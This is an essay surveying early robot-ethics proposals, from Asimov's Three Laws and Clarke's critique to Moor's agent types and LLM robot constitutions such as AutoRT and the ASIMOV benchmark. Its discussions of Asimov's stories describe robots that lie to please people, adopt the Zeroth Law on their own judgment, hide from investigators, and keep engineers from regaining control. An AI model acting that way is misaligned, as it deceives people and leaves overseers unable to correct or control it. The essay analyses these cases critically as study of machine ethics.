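# Early Proposals for How Robots Should Behave Morally Among People

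## What it means to set moral standards for robots

Since the early 1940s, writers, philosophers and engineers have proposed standards of conduct for robots that work among people. Some wrote rules for robots to follow, some built machines that weigh duties or predict consequences, and some drew up codes for the people who design and sell robots. Much of this work deals with cases where a robot runs exactly as its engineers intended and still treats someone badly.

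Suppose a care robot brings an elderly woman her tablets three times a day, and one day she refuses them. Wendell Wallach, who worked on technology and ethics at Yale University's bioethics centre, raised this kind of refusal in a talk for the Carnegie Council as a problem that is simple on one level and hard to solve fully. The robot could leave, ask why, come back in an hour, argue, or call a nurse. The collision sensors that let it approach her safely don't help it choose among these. The choice should depend on which drug it is, whether the woman understands what she is refusing, and how much say anyone else should have over what she swallows.

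Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued in *Why Machine Ethics?* that robots acting on their own need more than traditional product safety. A robot that causes harm unknowingly need not be blamed, any more than a toaster that catches fire, but someone is still hurt. The robot therefore has to take possible harms into account when it selects an action. It is hard to set a standard for this because, while an engineer can judge a chess program by whether it wins, there is no such specification for moral behaviour, and people disagree about what one would contain.

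Some critics reply that this is still safety, only more broadly defined. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, answer with a passer-by who stops a child, engrossed in her phone, from walking into a hole in the pavement. This keeps the child safe, but they argue that it is also a moral act because of the intention behind it. They concede that robots have no intentions, but say their designers do. The ethics then lies with the designers, and a critic could say the same of anyone who fits a guard rail. The example of the woman refusing her tablets is a better answer. A robot built only to protect her health would press her to take them, and the moral question is whether it may do so.

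### The robot, its makers and its users

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2006) separated three meanings of "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems that designers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. In the case of the tablets, the first covers what the robot does after the woman refuses. The second covers whether the manufacturer tested the robot with confused patients, and whether the care home bought it to get by with fewer nurses. The third would cover whether the woman does anything wrong by kicking the robot. The proposals described below concern the first two, not the separate debate about what people owe to robots.

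Asaro wanted a framework that could handle all of these together, because responsibility is spread across the whole system of people and machines. He gives the example of a hospital robot that dispenses drugs. "First come, first served" works until an epidemic causes a shortage, and then someone has to decide whose need is greatest. If the makers build in the hospital's existing policy, the robot enforces the morality of that policy, and people should be able to challenge it as they would challenge the hospital. By contrast, he thought an automated car was technically sophisticated but "morally simplistic", because if it is well designed and works as designed, nobody should get hurt, and the designers take over the driver's responsibility. He also warned that people would be tempted to call robots moral agents too early, and so escape responsibility for what they do through them.

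The subject divides into machine ethics, the attempt to make machines themselves act by moral standards, and roboethics, the ethics of the people who design, sell and use robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio chose the word "roboethics" for a symposium he chaired in Sanremo in 2004, according to Veruggio and Operto's *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (2010), though the *Roboethics* page of IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, dates the coinage to 2002. The research network EURON then backed a longer study, Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006). In their slides presenting the study, *The Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio and Operto state that their target is the ethics of human beings, "not the robot and its artificial ethics." An article in The Engineer gave a reason for this focus, which is that only a person with free will can have ethics, and robots have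 no free will.

Most machine ethicists can accept that robots have no ethics of their own and still want the medicine robot to handle a refusal well. Allen and colleagues aim at machines that act as if they were moral agents, and they leave open whether any machine could really be one. The terms vary between papers. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, uses "robot ethics" for what others call machine ethics, while Winfield and colleagues use the same phrase for the human side, which they describe as by far the larger branch.

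### What makes an act right

Building moral standards into a robot requires some view of what makes one action better than another. Moral philosophy offers several, and a different set of facts about the woman and her tablets matters under each.

A consequentialist theory judges actions by their results. The best-known version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A consequentialist robot would list its options, estimate the outcomes of each, multiply the value of every outcome by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. If the tablet is a vitamin, missing a dose would do almost no harm and an argument would upset her, so the robot should go away. If the tablet prevents seizures, the highest total may come from pressing her to take it, or even hiding it in her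 food. Wallach pointed out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that a computer would need to know a great deal about the world and human psychology to make this calculation. It would also have no natural point at which to stop calculating, because the consequences of an action continue indefinitely.

A deontological theory requires or forbids some actions whatever their results. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Hiding tablets in food does badly on that test because, if all carers deceived patients for the patients' own good, patients would stop trusting what carers gave them and the deception would stop working. Hiding the tablets also fails to treat the woman as someone who makes her own decisions. On this view the robot may explain and ask, but it may not trick her or force her, even if she will fall ill. In software such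 a duty becomes a hard constraint, one the program never violates. But hard constraints can conflict, and a robot that must never override a patient and must never let one come to harm may have no permitted action left.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character, in this case from what a kind, honest and patient nurse would do. Such a nurse would probably notice first that the woman is frightened, or that yesterday's tablets made her sick. Allen and colleagues describe the design task from this view as "a problem of moral psychology, not moral calculation", meaning that the robot needs the right tendencies to react more than it needs a theory.

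The philosopher Jonathan Dancy made a related argument in an online exchange that followed Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). Dancy wanted machines to do what a wise or virtuous person would do, but he thought it a mistake to require that they do so by following principles. He argued that people who understand negligence can recognise it case by case without any general criteria, and that a slight difference between two situations can change what is right. He did not require machines to resemble good people in every respect. For example, a machine need not regret a duty it had to neglect, as a good person would. Allen conceded much of this but still thought principles were useful as rules of thumb, because a feature that mattered in one case might matter in the next and is worth checking for.

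The British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. In medicine these usually include doing the patient good, avoiding harm and respecting her choices. In the vitamin case, respecting her choice easily outweighs the other duties. In the seizure drug case, preventing harm may justify calling a nurse against her wishes, but not deceiving her. For a programmer these duties resemble soft constraints, which a program can relax when something more important is at stake. Ross's account fits how people argue about such cases, but it gives no formula for deciding which duty is stronger, and Allen doubted that any higher principle could settle these conflicts. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson tried to derive a ranking from ethicists' judgments, for a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine.

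### How much the machine decides

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished operational from functional morality. Operational morality is good conduct that results from the choices of a machine's designers and users. A childproof lock on a medicine cupboard has it because someone foresaw the danger, even though the lock itself makes no judgments. Functional morality is a machine's own capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations. A care robot would have some if it could tell a considered refusal from a confused one and respond differently to each. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praised the choice of functional morality as a goal because it requires less than full conscious agency, and so does not rule out artificial moral agents from the start. In this literature, an artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into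 account when it chooses what to do.

Wallach and Allen placed machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. In Yale Scientific's example, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat senses the temperature and can turn on a furnace by itself. A machine can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but hardly any sensitivity to moral considerations, and a program that advises on medical ethics is the opposite.

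Operational morality is enough as long as designers can foresee the situations a machine will meet. Wallach thought they were becoming less able to do so as machines moved into more open settings. Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of people in different companies build the parts of a complex system, and none of them may fully understand how the whole will respond to something new. The care robot's makers can plan for a refusal, but they will find it harder to plan for a woman who refuses because her daughter has just told her by phone that the doctor changed the prescription.

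Designers who want functional morality can take two broad approaches. In a top-down approach, they start from a rule or theory, such as the Ten Commandments or the utilitarian principle, and design the robot's control system around it. In a bottom-up approach, they leave the rules unstated and let the system learn from experience, rewarding good behaviour. (Winfield and colleagues use the two terms the other way round.) A top-down medicine robot might have a rule to accept a competent patient's refusal and report it if the drug is on a critical list, but someone would have to define "competent". A bottom-up robot would go through many refusals and receive a reward when it handled one well. If the trainers rewarded it whenever a patient swallowed a tablet, it could learn to nag patients. Allen and colleagues note that moral upbringing does not work reliably even on humans, which raises the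 question of how well it would work on machines.

Allen, Smit and Wallach surveyed both approaches in *Artificial morality* (2005) and favoured a hybrid. Asaro objected that they were treating moral reasoning as one general-purpose engineering problem. He expected progress from robots that reason morally about a limited task under real social pressure. The machines people later built support his view, since they handle little beyond medication reminders or keeping a person out of a hole. Whichever approach designers take, the robot also has to perceive what is morally relevant. Winfield and colleagues stress that this is hard even in a laboratory, since the same event carries more risk for a frail person than for a fit one, and the presence of a nurse also changes the situation.

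The American philosopher James Moor drew finer distinctions in 2006, and the field still uses them. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, explains them with everyday examples:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. The robot jockeys that race camels in Qatar reduce the exploitation of the children who used to ride.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. An aircraft device that warns pilots when they fly too near the ground is one.
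- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in varied situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor's example is fictional: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult their laws before they act.
- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

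Moor recommended aiming for explicit ethical agents, because aiming for full agents would be too ambitious and settling for implicit ones would be "to be content with too little". But he allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree, so the boundary he cared about most is also the least sharp. By 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of just five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics in constrained laboratory settings, and they called these robots only "arguably" explicit. Czyszczoń (2025) examined whether Moor's scheme is still useful for regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

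Moor suggested testing a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers. But he considered competence only part of the assessment. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, and she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself. The same is true of the tablets, so skill at moral reasoning is not enough to establish which decisions people should hand over to a robot.

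### The proposals by date

- **1942:** Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" sets out the Three Laws, under which fictional robots must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority.
- **1991:** James Gips proposes that robots reason from philosophers' ethical theories.
- **1993:** Roger Clarke begins a two-part examination of the Three Laws as an engineering specification.
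- **1994:** Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni design a planner that keeps softbots, software agents that act on files and networks, from doing harm.
- **2005:** The Andersons and Chris Armen present programs that learn from ethicists' judgments how to weigh duties.
- **2006:** Veruggio coordinates the European roadmap for roboethics.
- **2007:** Ronald Arkin describes an ethical governor, a component that blocks an armed robot's proposed action if it breaks the rules.
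- **2010:** A group of British researchers drafts principles for the people who design, build and use robots.
- **2014:** Alan Winfield and colleagues test a robot that predicts what each of its possible actions would do to itself and to others.
- **2015:** Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz demonstrate a robot that can refuse a human's order and say why.

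## Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and how they fail in his stories

The best-known standard of conduct for robots comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics bind the robots in most of his stories, in this order of priority:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must obey "the orders given it by human beings", unless one of them conflicts with the First Law.
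3. It must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The First Law forbids robots to hurt people, and its second half, the inaction clause, also requires robots to rescue them. Asimov said he included the clause because of a satirical poem in which Arthur Hugh Clough repeats the commandment against killing but adds that nobody need try too hard to keep others alive.

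When Asimov began writing about robots, most robots in science fiction destroyed their makers. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) traced this plot to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out humanity, and wrote that he soon grew tired of it. He preferred to think of a robot as another manufactured object. He reasoned that engineers would build safeguards into a robot's thinking, just as knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, though he allowed that the safeguards might not be perfect.

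Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, dates the laws to 1940, when Asimov formulated them with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Asimov credited a conversation with Campbell that December, while Campbell said Asimov already had the laws in mind and only needed to state them. The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942.

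### A robot caught between two laws

Asimov's *Runaround* (1942) takes place on Mercury, where two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, depend on banks of photo-cells to protect them from the sun. The cells are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends Speedy, a new and very expensive robot, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back, and its radio signal shows it circling the pool. When the men get near, it staggers as if drunk and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

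Powell works out the cause. Each law sets up a "potential" in a robot's brain, a push towards or away from an action. Donovan gave his order casually, so the push from the Second Law was weak. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this model because the robots were so expensive. Near the pool, carbon monoxide is seeping out of the ground, and at Mercury's temperatures it corrodes iron. The danger grows as Speedy approaches, until at a certain distance the Third Law's push back equals the Second Law's push forward.

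The story has no equations, but the mechanism is easy to write down. Let *c* be the strength of the command, *D(r)* the danger at distance *r* from the pool, and *k* the weight that the makers gave to self-preservation. Speedy advances while *c* > *kD(r)*, retreats while *c* < *kD(r)*, and settles at the distance where *c* = *kD(r)*. If the danger is the same on every side, the points at that distance form a circle. A firmer order would have raised *c* and shrunk the circle, and a firm enough one would have sent Speedy all the way in. (The balance fixes only the distance. Powell never quite explains why Speedy runs round the circle instead of standing still on it.)

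A strict ranking of the laws would not produce this behavior. If the Second Law always beat the Third, even a casual order would override any danger to the robot, and Speedy would go straight to the pool and either bring back the selenium or corrode on the way. Self-preservation would matter only for choices the order left open, such as which of two equally quick routes to take. So the stories treat the laws as competing forces that vary in strength, and the numbered order describes only which law is usually stronger.

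Building a robot this way makes sense, because under a strict ranking one careless sentence could destroy a machine that Powell calls "as expensive as a battleship". But the robot's behaviour then depends on quantities its users can't see. Donovan didn't know that his tone of voice mattered. The failure also comes from what Speedy didn't know, because Donovan never told it that two men would die without the selenium. If it had known, the inaction clause should have sent it in whatever the danger.

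Donovan first tries increasing the danger. The men have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, where the heat makes the acid give off carbon monoxide. Speedy retreats from the gas towards the men, but soon drifts back to its circle. Changing the strength of the order or the danger only moves the point where the two balance. Powell then tries to trigger the First Law by walking too far into the sunlight to get back by himself. One of the old robots, built never to move without a rider, comes after him and ignores his order to stop. Speedy returns to normal and carries him into the shade. Donovan later sends it to a different pool, this time with an urgent order, and it returns in 42 minutes.

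### Whether hurt feelings are harm

In "Runaround", the First Law outweighs the other two. "Liar!", which Asimov (1950) collected with "Runaround" and seven other stories in *I, Robot*, shows that the First Law can fail even when it doesn't conflict with the others. A manufacturing accident has produced Herbie, a robot that reads minds. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a colleague, and Herbie tells her that the colleague loves her too. It tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Both statements are false, and Calvin learns that Herbie lied to her when her colleague mentions that he is getting married.

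Calvin then realizes what has happened. The First Law does not specify which kinds of harm it forbids. Herbie knows what answer each person hopes for and that any other would hurt them, so it gives everyone the answer they want.

Excluding feelings from the definition of harm would not solve the problem, because a robot could then torment people as long as it didn't injure them physically. Herbie fails partly because it considers only immediate pain. Its lie hurts Calvin far more when she discovers it than the truth would have at the start, and a robot that considered how people would feel a week later would have told fewer lies.

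Bogert and the director want to know what went wrong during Herbie's assembly. Herbie knows, but they would be humiliated to learn it from a machine and also hurt if it kept the answer from them. Calvin keeps repeating the two halves of this dilemma until Herbie collapses, permanently insane. Looking ahead would not have saved Herbie, because either choice hurts them, and ranking the laws doesn't help because both demands come from the First Law. Herbie needs a way to compare one hurt with another, and the First Law doesn't include one. Asimov added one later, in a novel Clarke quotes, where robots prefer truth to falsehood when the harms are roughly equal and choose unpredictably when they are exactly equal.

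### With and without the inaction clause

"Little Lost Robot", also in *I, Robot*, begins with a problem caused by the inaction clause. Technicians at a space base sometimes have to work briefly in weak gamma radiation. Half an hour does them no harm, but the nearest robot rushes in each time to drag them out. Stronger fields destroy the robot's brain before it can reach them. When the technicians explain that they are safe, the robots answer that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Ordering the robots to keep out doesn't work either, because human safety outranks obedience.

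The clause sets no minimum level of risk for a rescue, so people near these robots cannot choose to take even a small risk themselves. Jack Williamson took the same idea to its extreme in his 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots guard people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do.

The base therefore obtains a few robots whose First Law forbids only harming a human being. Calvin is appalled. She explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch the weight and so would not be harming him by letting go. It could then change its mind, and the falling weight would kill the man without any further action by the robot. Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination". Most people would say that the robot had killed the man, but a law would have to apply to the whole sequence to forbid this, because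 the shortened law allows each step when the steps are checked one at a time.

One of the modified robots then disappears. An irritated physicist has told it to go and lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among sixty-two ordinary robots of the same model. Calvin tries to identify it by having a weight fall towards a seated man, with a force beam to knock the weight aside at the last instant. The ordinary robots jump forward every time because they can't help it. The modified robot chooses to jump too, so Calvin can't tell it from the others.

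For the next trial, Calvin tells the robots that cables carrying a lethal current lie between them and the man. She expects the ordinary robots to run to their deaths anyway and the modified one to stay seated. All sixty-three stay seated. When she questions them, they explain that one of them had pointed out the night before that a robot killed on the way would save nobody and could not save anyone else later.

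This is a reasonable argument, and robots with the complete First Law accepted it. The inaction clause therefore depends on a robot's estimate of whether a rescue would succeed, which another robot with its own motives can change by talking to it.

People can exploit a robot's ignorance in a similar way. HRI Podcast's *The Laws of Robotics* (2021) cites Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, in which one robot puts poison on an arrow without knowing it is poison, and a second robot, equally unaware, hands the arrow to a boy. As far as either can tell, it has not broken the First Law. The novel's detective concludes that the law covers only the harm a robot knows about, so a murderer can divide a killing into tasks that each look innocent.

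### The Zeroth Law

The Three Laws protect individuals rather than humanity as a whole. Under a strict reading of the First Law, a robot would have to protect one person even if this put the survival of the species at risk. Clarke points out that Asimov had noticed this limitation by 1950, when he wrote about machines that ran the world's economy for the good of humanity. In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, robots see a catastrophe coming, but the laws prevent them from acting against the people responsible for it.

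The robots respond with a new law, which Asimov numbered zero because it ranks above the others. The Zeroth Law forbids a robot to injure humanity or, "through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". Each of the original laws gains an exception for cases where it conflicts with the new one. The robots reason their way to the Zeroth Law without an engineer installing it. They do so partly because they realise that people can already change what the First Law requires by redefining "human being" for a robot.

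A human roboticist in the novel immediately objects that humanity is an abstraction. She argues that a robot can see a particular person and whether that person is hurt, but nobody can point to humanity or observe an injury to it. The robot later answers that one can detect a hum from the Earth's whole population thinking, and imagine a similar hum across the galaxy, so one can point to humanity.

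The reply is weak, because sensing that billions of minds exist is different from knowing whether a policy will leave them better or worse off in a hundred years, and an ordinary robot could not sense even that much. The objection goes too far if it means nobody could ever recognise an injury to humanity, since a virus that threatened to kill everyone would plainly be one. But a robot rarely faces anything so clear. It would usually have to weigh a certain injury to someone in front of it against a guess about everyone else. Another robot in the novel complains that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the new law deals with "vague groups and probabilities".

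Asimov seems to have agreed. Giskard, a telepathic robot and the first to act on the Zeroth Law, cannot be sure its choice was good for humanity, and the uncertainty destroys its brain. In a novel from the following year, Giskard's successor admits that the law was an answer in theory, but that in practice the robots could never decide. Clarke adds that the new law makes robots more paternalistic, because they adopt it after judging that they can apply it better than anyone else.

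### Anderson's case against the laws

Most of these failures injure or endanger people, but "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) shows how the laws can endanger a robot. Andrew, a household robot with a talent for woodcarving, earns money, wins his freedom in court and starts to wear clothes. While he is on his way to the library, some bullies order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law obliges him to obey, and he can't defend himself without risking a breach of the First. A human friend arrives in time to save him.

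In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005), the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson draws on this story to argue that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics. She holds that this is true whether or not robots have moral standing, which would mean that others ought to take their interests into account.

Andrew, the robot in Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man," passes nearly every test that philosophers have proposed for moral standing. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer tied moral standing to the capacity for suffering and enjoyment, and Andrew says that he enjoys carving and quivers when bullies threaten him. Kant required self-consciousness, which Andrew shows when he asks a robot surgeon to operate on him. Michael Tooley held that a being can have a right only if it can want what the right protects, and Andrew tells a judge that he wishes to be free. If a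 robot is like Andrew, then it is wrong to build it to serve anyone who gives it an order.

Anderson uses Kant's view of animals to argue against mistreating robots even if they have no moral standing. Kant thought that people owe nothing to animals directly but should still treat them well, because those who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. The Three Laws leave a robot unable to resist cruelty, and people who get used to abusing something that looks and acts human may go on to abuse humans. Anderson notes that after tormenting Andrew, the bullies insult the man who rescues him. She thinks the argument becomes stronger the more a robot resembles a person.

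The argument about robots like Andrew is sound but limited. If a machine is a person, a law that makes it obey everyone is a law for slaves, as James Gips had also charged in 1991. *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* goes further, arguing that the stories show such a command structure cannot work at all. But Asimov could settle what Andrew feels by writing it. Anderson concedes that capacities like feeling would be hard to establish in a real robot, because a sceptic can always say that someone programmed it to talk that way. The argument from moral standing gives no reason to reject the laws for a machine that hands out tablets.

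Her second argument therefore has to cover nearly every robot ever built, and she supports its empirical claim with only Kant's opinion and a scene from a story. The scene doesn't even illustrate the claim well. The bullies may insult the rescuer because they were already bullies, not because they had abused a robot. And if abusing robots does coarsen people, the obvious remedy is a rule that restricts people, just as laws against cruelty to animals restrict their owners.

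A narrower objection to the Second Law still holds. The law lets any stranger command a robot for any purpose that doesn't hurt a human, and this defect matters to the robot's owner even if the robot feels nothing. Robin Murphy and David Woods later proposed replacement laws under which a robot's response depends on the person's role.

A stronger Third Law might also repair Asimov's own system. In the passage Anderson quotes, Andrew could not have stopped the bullies if they had ordered him forcefully enough. This implies, as in "Runaround", that a stronger Third Law might have let him refuse or walk away. In later novels, the Third Law is stronger on some worlds, and robots there question an order to destroy themselves unless someone gives them a good reason.

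### What Asimov claimed for the laws

Anderson also reads "The Bicentennial Man" as Asimov's own rejection of the Three Laws. Asimov clearly wants readers to feel that the laws are unjust to Andrew, but he continued to recommend them for other robots. Asked whether engineers would really use them, he answered in 1981 that they were the only way for rational people to deal with robots, "or with anything else", and added sadly that people are not always rational. In *The Complete Robot* (1982), he reported with pleasure that people working in artificial intelligence sometimes told him the laws would serve as a good guide.

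In 1964 Asimov called the Three Laws "the non-existent basis of a non-existent science" and found it embarrassing that people might remember him for them, though he hoped that something like them would exist one day. As a writer he valued their flaws, because their sixty-one words were just ambiguous enough to supply the conflicts that new stories needed. As HRI Podcast puts it, "We cannot accuse Asimov of ignorance," so it is a little unfair to present the Laws' failures as flaws he had overlooked.

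Asimov's most defensible and least ambitious claim was that the laws already apply to every tool. A tool should be safe to use, do its job unless that endangers the user, and last unless its job or someone's safety requires its destruction. A circuit breaker that cuts the power to a faulty drill fits this description well. The drill needs no concept of harm because its designers decided in advance what counts as harm, which makes this operational morality.

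The laws fail in the stories when Speedy and Herbie have to interpret the words "harm" and "order" for themselves in situations that nobody planned for. The industrial robots that Asimov admired in 1982 had safety features but made no such judgments. In 1993, Clarke examined whether engineers could turn the laws into a specification for machines that do make them.

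## Clarke's test of the laws as an engineering specification, and robots given written rules

Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and academic in information technology, treated Asimov's Three Laws as an engineering specification and the stories as thought experiments that tested it. His two-part article appeared in *IEEE Computer* in December 1993 and January 1994. Asimov had imagined rules that would reliably control partly autonomous machines, and Clarke asked whether this could be achieved outside fiction.

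Clarke admitted that this test might be unfair to Asimov. He went ahead because working roboticists and programmers knew the laws so well that he thought the laws influenced the field, perhaps without anyone noticing. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager.

Invented cases are fair evidence against a specification, because handling even one case wrongly is a defect. But Asimov's stories can't show how often such a defect would matter in practice, since he picked situations in which the laws would go wrong.

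### Seven kinds of difficulty

Clarke sorted the problems in the stories into seven classes:

- Ambiguous terms. In one story a robot receives the order to pull a bar "firmly" and, being much stronger than a person, bends it and ruins the controls of an experiment. "Human" is ambiguous too, as Asimov's robots noticed before they adopted the Zeroth Law.
- Judgment. Almost any action puts somebody at some risk, so a robot has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Asimov's first robot, Robbie, knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor.
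- Complexity. A robot's earlier orders and its experience can change the strength of each law, in addition to the factors that trapped Speedy. The robot also has to choose how fast and how hard to act.
- Deadlock. Two people may be in equal danger, or give contradictory orders of equal force. A robot that stops to gather more information may act too late.
- Audit of compliance. Someone has to make sure that every robot contains the laws, that nobody has tampered with them, and that they still work when the robot is under attack or receives bad data.
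- Autonomy. People who hand control to a robot may be unable to take it back, because the First Law allows it to disobey them for their own safety. One of Asimov's robots keeps engineers out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can.
- Adaptation. Values change while old robots stay in service. If the effects of a value are scattered throughout a robot's software, nobody can simply take it out and put in another.

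Clarke added cases of his own. In one, a person threatens to kill himself unless a robot hurts somebody else. In another, an attacker tells a robot guard to do nothing until called. The robot would then stand by during a murder unless the laws still operate while it waits.

Ambiguity, judgment, complexity and deadlock concern what the laws require in a particular case. Audit, autonomy and adaptation would still be problems even if the laws were clear, because they concern whether people can check a robot's rules, overrule the robot and change the rules later.

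### The laws that Asimov left unstated

Clarke also noticed that the laws, even with the Zeroth Law, do not account for how Asimov's robots behave. The stories rely on further unstated rules, which he wrote out as an extended set.

| Rule | What it requires of a robot | The gap it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | It may not act unless its actions are subject to the laws. | The original laws do not stop a robot in which they have failed. |
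| Law Zero | It may not injure humanity or let humanity come to harm. | The First Law protects only individuals. |
| Law One | It may not injure a human or let one come to harm, unless this would violate a higher law. | This is Asimov's First Law, made subordinate to Law Zero. |
| Law Two | It must obey humans and, after them, the robots placed above it, unless a higher law forbids this. | Some of Asimov's robots supervise others, but the original laws give them no authority. |
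| Law Three | It must protect the robots placed above it and, after them, itself, unless a higher law forbids this. | A team of robots may depend on its supervisor. |
| Law Four | It must perform its programmed duties, unless a higher law forbids this. | People would otherwise have to order every task. |
| Procreation Law | It may not help to design or make a robot that is not subject to the laws. | Robots that build robots could otherwise produce lawless ones. |

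The Meta-Law comes from a claim in Asimov's first robot story that a robot would stop working long before its First Law could go wrong. Clarke pointed out that this would require an additional controller to watch for any possible breach and then report it or shut the robot down. Somebody would have to audit this controller, and Clarke suspected that it would strain both the technology and its underlying science.

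The Procreation Law binds only robots, so it could not have stopped the people in "Little Lost Robot" who wanted robots with a shortened First Law. Clarke accepted that governments would have to ban manufacturers from building such robots.

Law Four makes robots useful without constant instructions, but the programmed duties it covers rank below a robot's own survival. Oddly, a firefighting robot would therefore need a direct order to enter a burning building with nobody inside.

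None of the new laws defines "harm" or "human", and they bring in new terms that need definitions of their own, such as which robot is "above" another. Clarke found these laws easy to write and took the need for them as a warning. The original three were attractive because they were simple, and every repair made them less so. He argued that a real set would have to rest on ethics as well as engineering, which would make writing it a political process. The probable result was a document in "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could implement. (Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried a formal approach to harm later in 1994, for softbots.)

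Clarke ended with a stronger claim, that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules. The stories do not establish this, and the drill with its circuit breaker is a counterexample. They do support the weaker claim that the effect of rules written in everyday words depends mostly on the judgment of whatever applies them. Clarke advised using the laws as guidelines for the people who design, test and operate robots, and settling in advance who is legally responsible for any harm.

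### Rules as text for a language model

In 1994 a fuzzy document was useless for controlling a robot, and it remained so for years. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that when roboticists were asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, they objected that the laws were in English: "how the heck do you program that?" Large language models removed this obstacle. A developer can now write a list of rules in ordinary sentences, called a robot constitution, and include it in the input the model uses to decide what the robot should do.

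Google DeepMind tried a constitution, a set of written rules, on a fleet of robots in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) wanted robots to find their own tasks to practise, so that recordings of the practice could train better control software. Each robot drives around until it finds objects to handle. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, describes the scene and names five objects in it. A language model then uses the constitution and this description to propose tasks.

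The first proposals may break the rules, so the system uses a second prompt to have a language model criticise them. For each proposed task, the model either picks a way to do it, such as handing control to a human operator, or gives a reason to reject it. The system then chooses at random among the remaining tasks.

AutoRT's constitution begins with rules adapted from Asimov's. Safety rules then steer the robot away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. Other rules describe the robot's physical limits, such as its maximum load and single arm, so that it doesn't, for example, try to hold a fridge open while taking out a drink. A final rule passes on a person's command, if there is one.

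Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. More than 20 ran at once at the peak, and each supervisor watched three to five. At that time, the robots were much better at proposing tasks than at carrying them out. Most attempts used a scripted picking routine, which succeeded 21% of the time. RT-2, a learned model that controls a robot's movements directly, succeeded in 4.7% of its 936 attempts.

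This is weak evidence about the constitution itself. Ahn and colleagues judged their system mainly by how varied its data were, so we can't tell from the 77,000 attempts how many harmful ones the rules prevented. The safety rules also avoid most of the hard cases by keeping robots away from people. Clarke had found a similar remedy in Asimov, where robots are kept out of the operating theatre so that they don't face life-and-death medical choices. But a robot that brings an elderly woman her tablets can't keep away from her. Ahn and colleagues also warned that language models come with no safety guarantees even when the instructions are right, and they added conventional robot controls alongside the constitution.

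### How the ASIMOV benchmark works

People wrote AutoRT's rules by hand. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind group that included some of the same researchers generated rules automatically and built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare them. The benchmark covers what Sermanet and colleagues call semantic safety, the common-sense limits that are too numerous to list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

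Staging such accidents would be dangerous, so the researchers generated pictures of risky scenes instead. One part of the benchmark starts from ordinary pictures taken in homes and offices by robots and people with head-mounted cameras. A vision-language model suggests a way to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edits the picture accordingly. The vision-language model then generates several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing the table.

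Another part starts from about 338,000 injury reports from American emergency departments in 2023. A model generates descriptions of the moments before an accident, such as someone slicing carrots, along with an instruction, such as to forget the blade guard. There are also ethical dilemmas, many from science fiction, and a small set of pictures with handwritten instructions, such as "Place finger under this", that nobody can judge without seeing the picture. The process produced nearly three million instructions, but the scores are based on only the 1,140 that people labelled.

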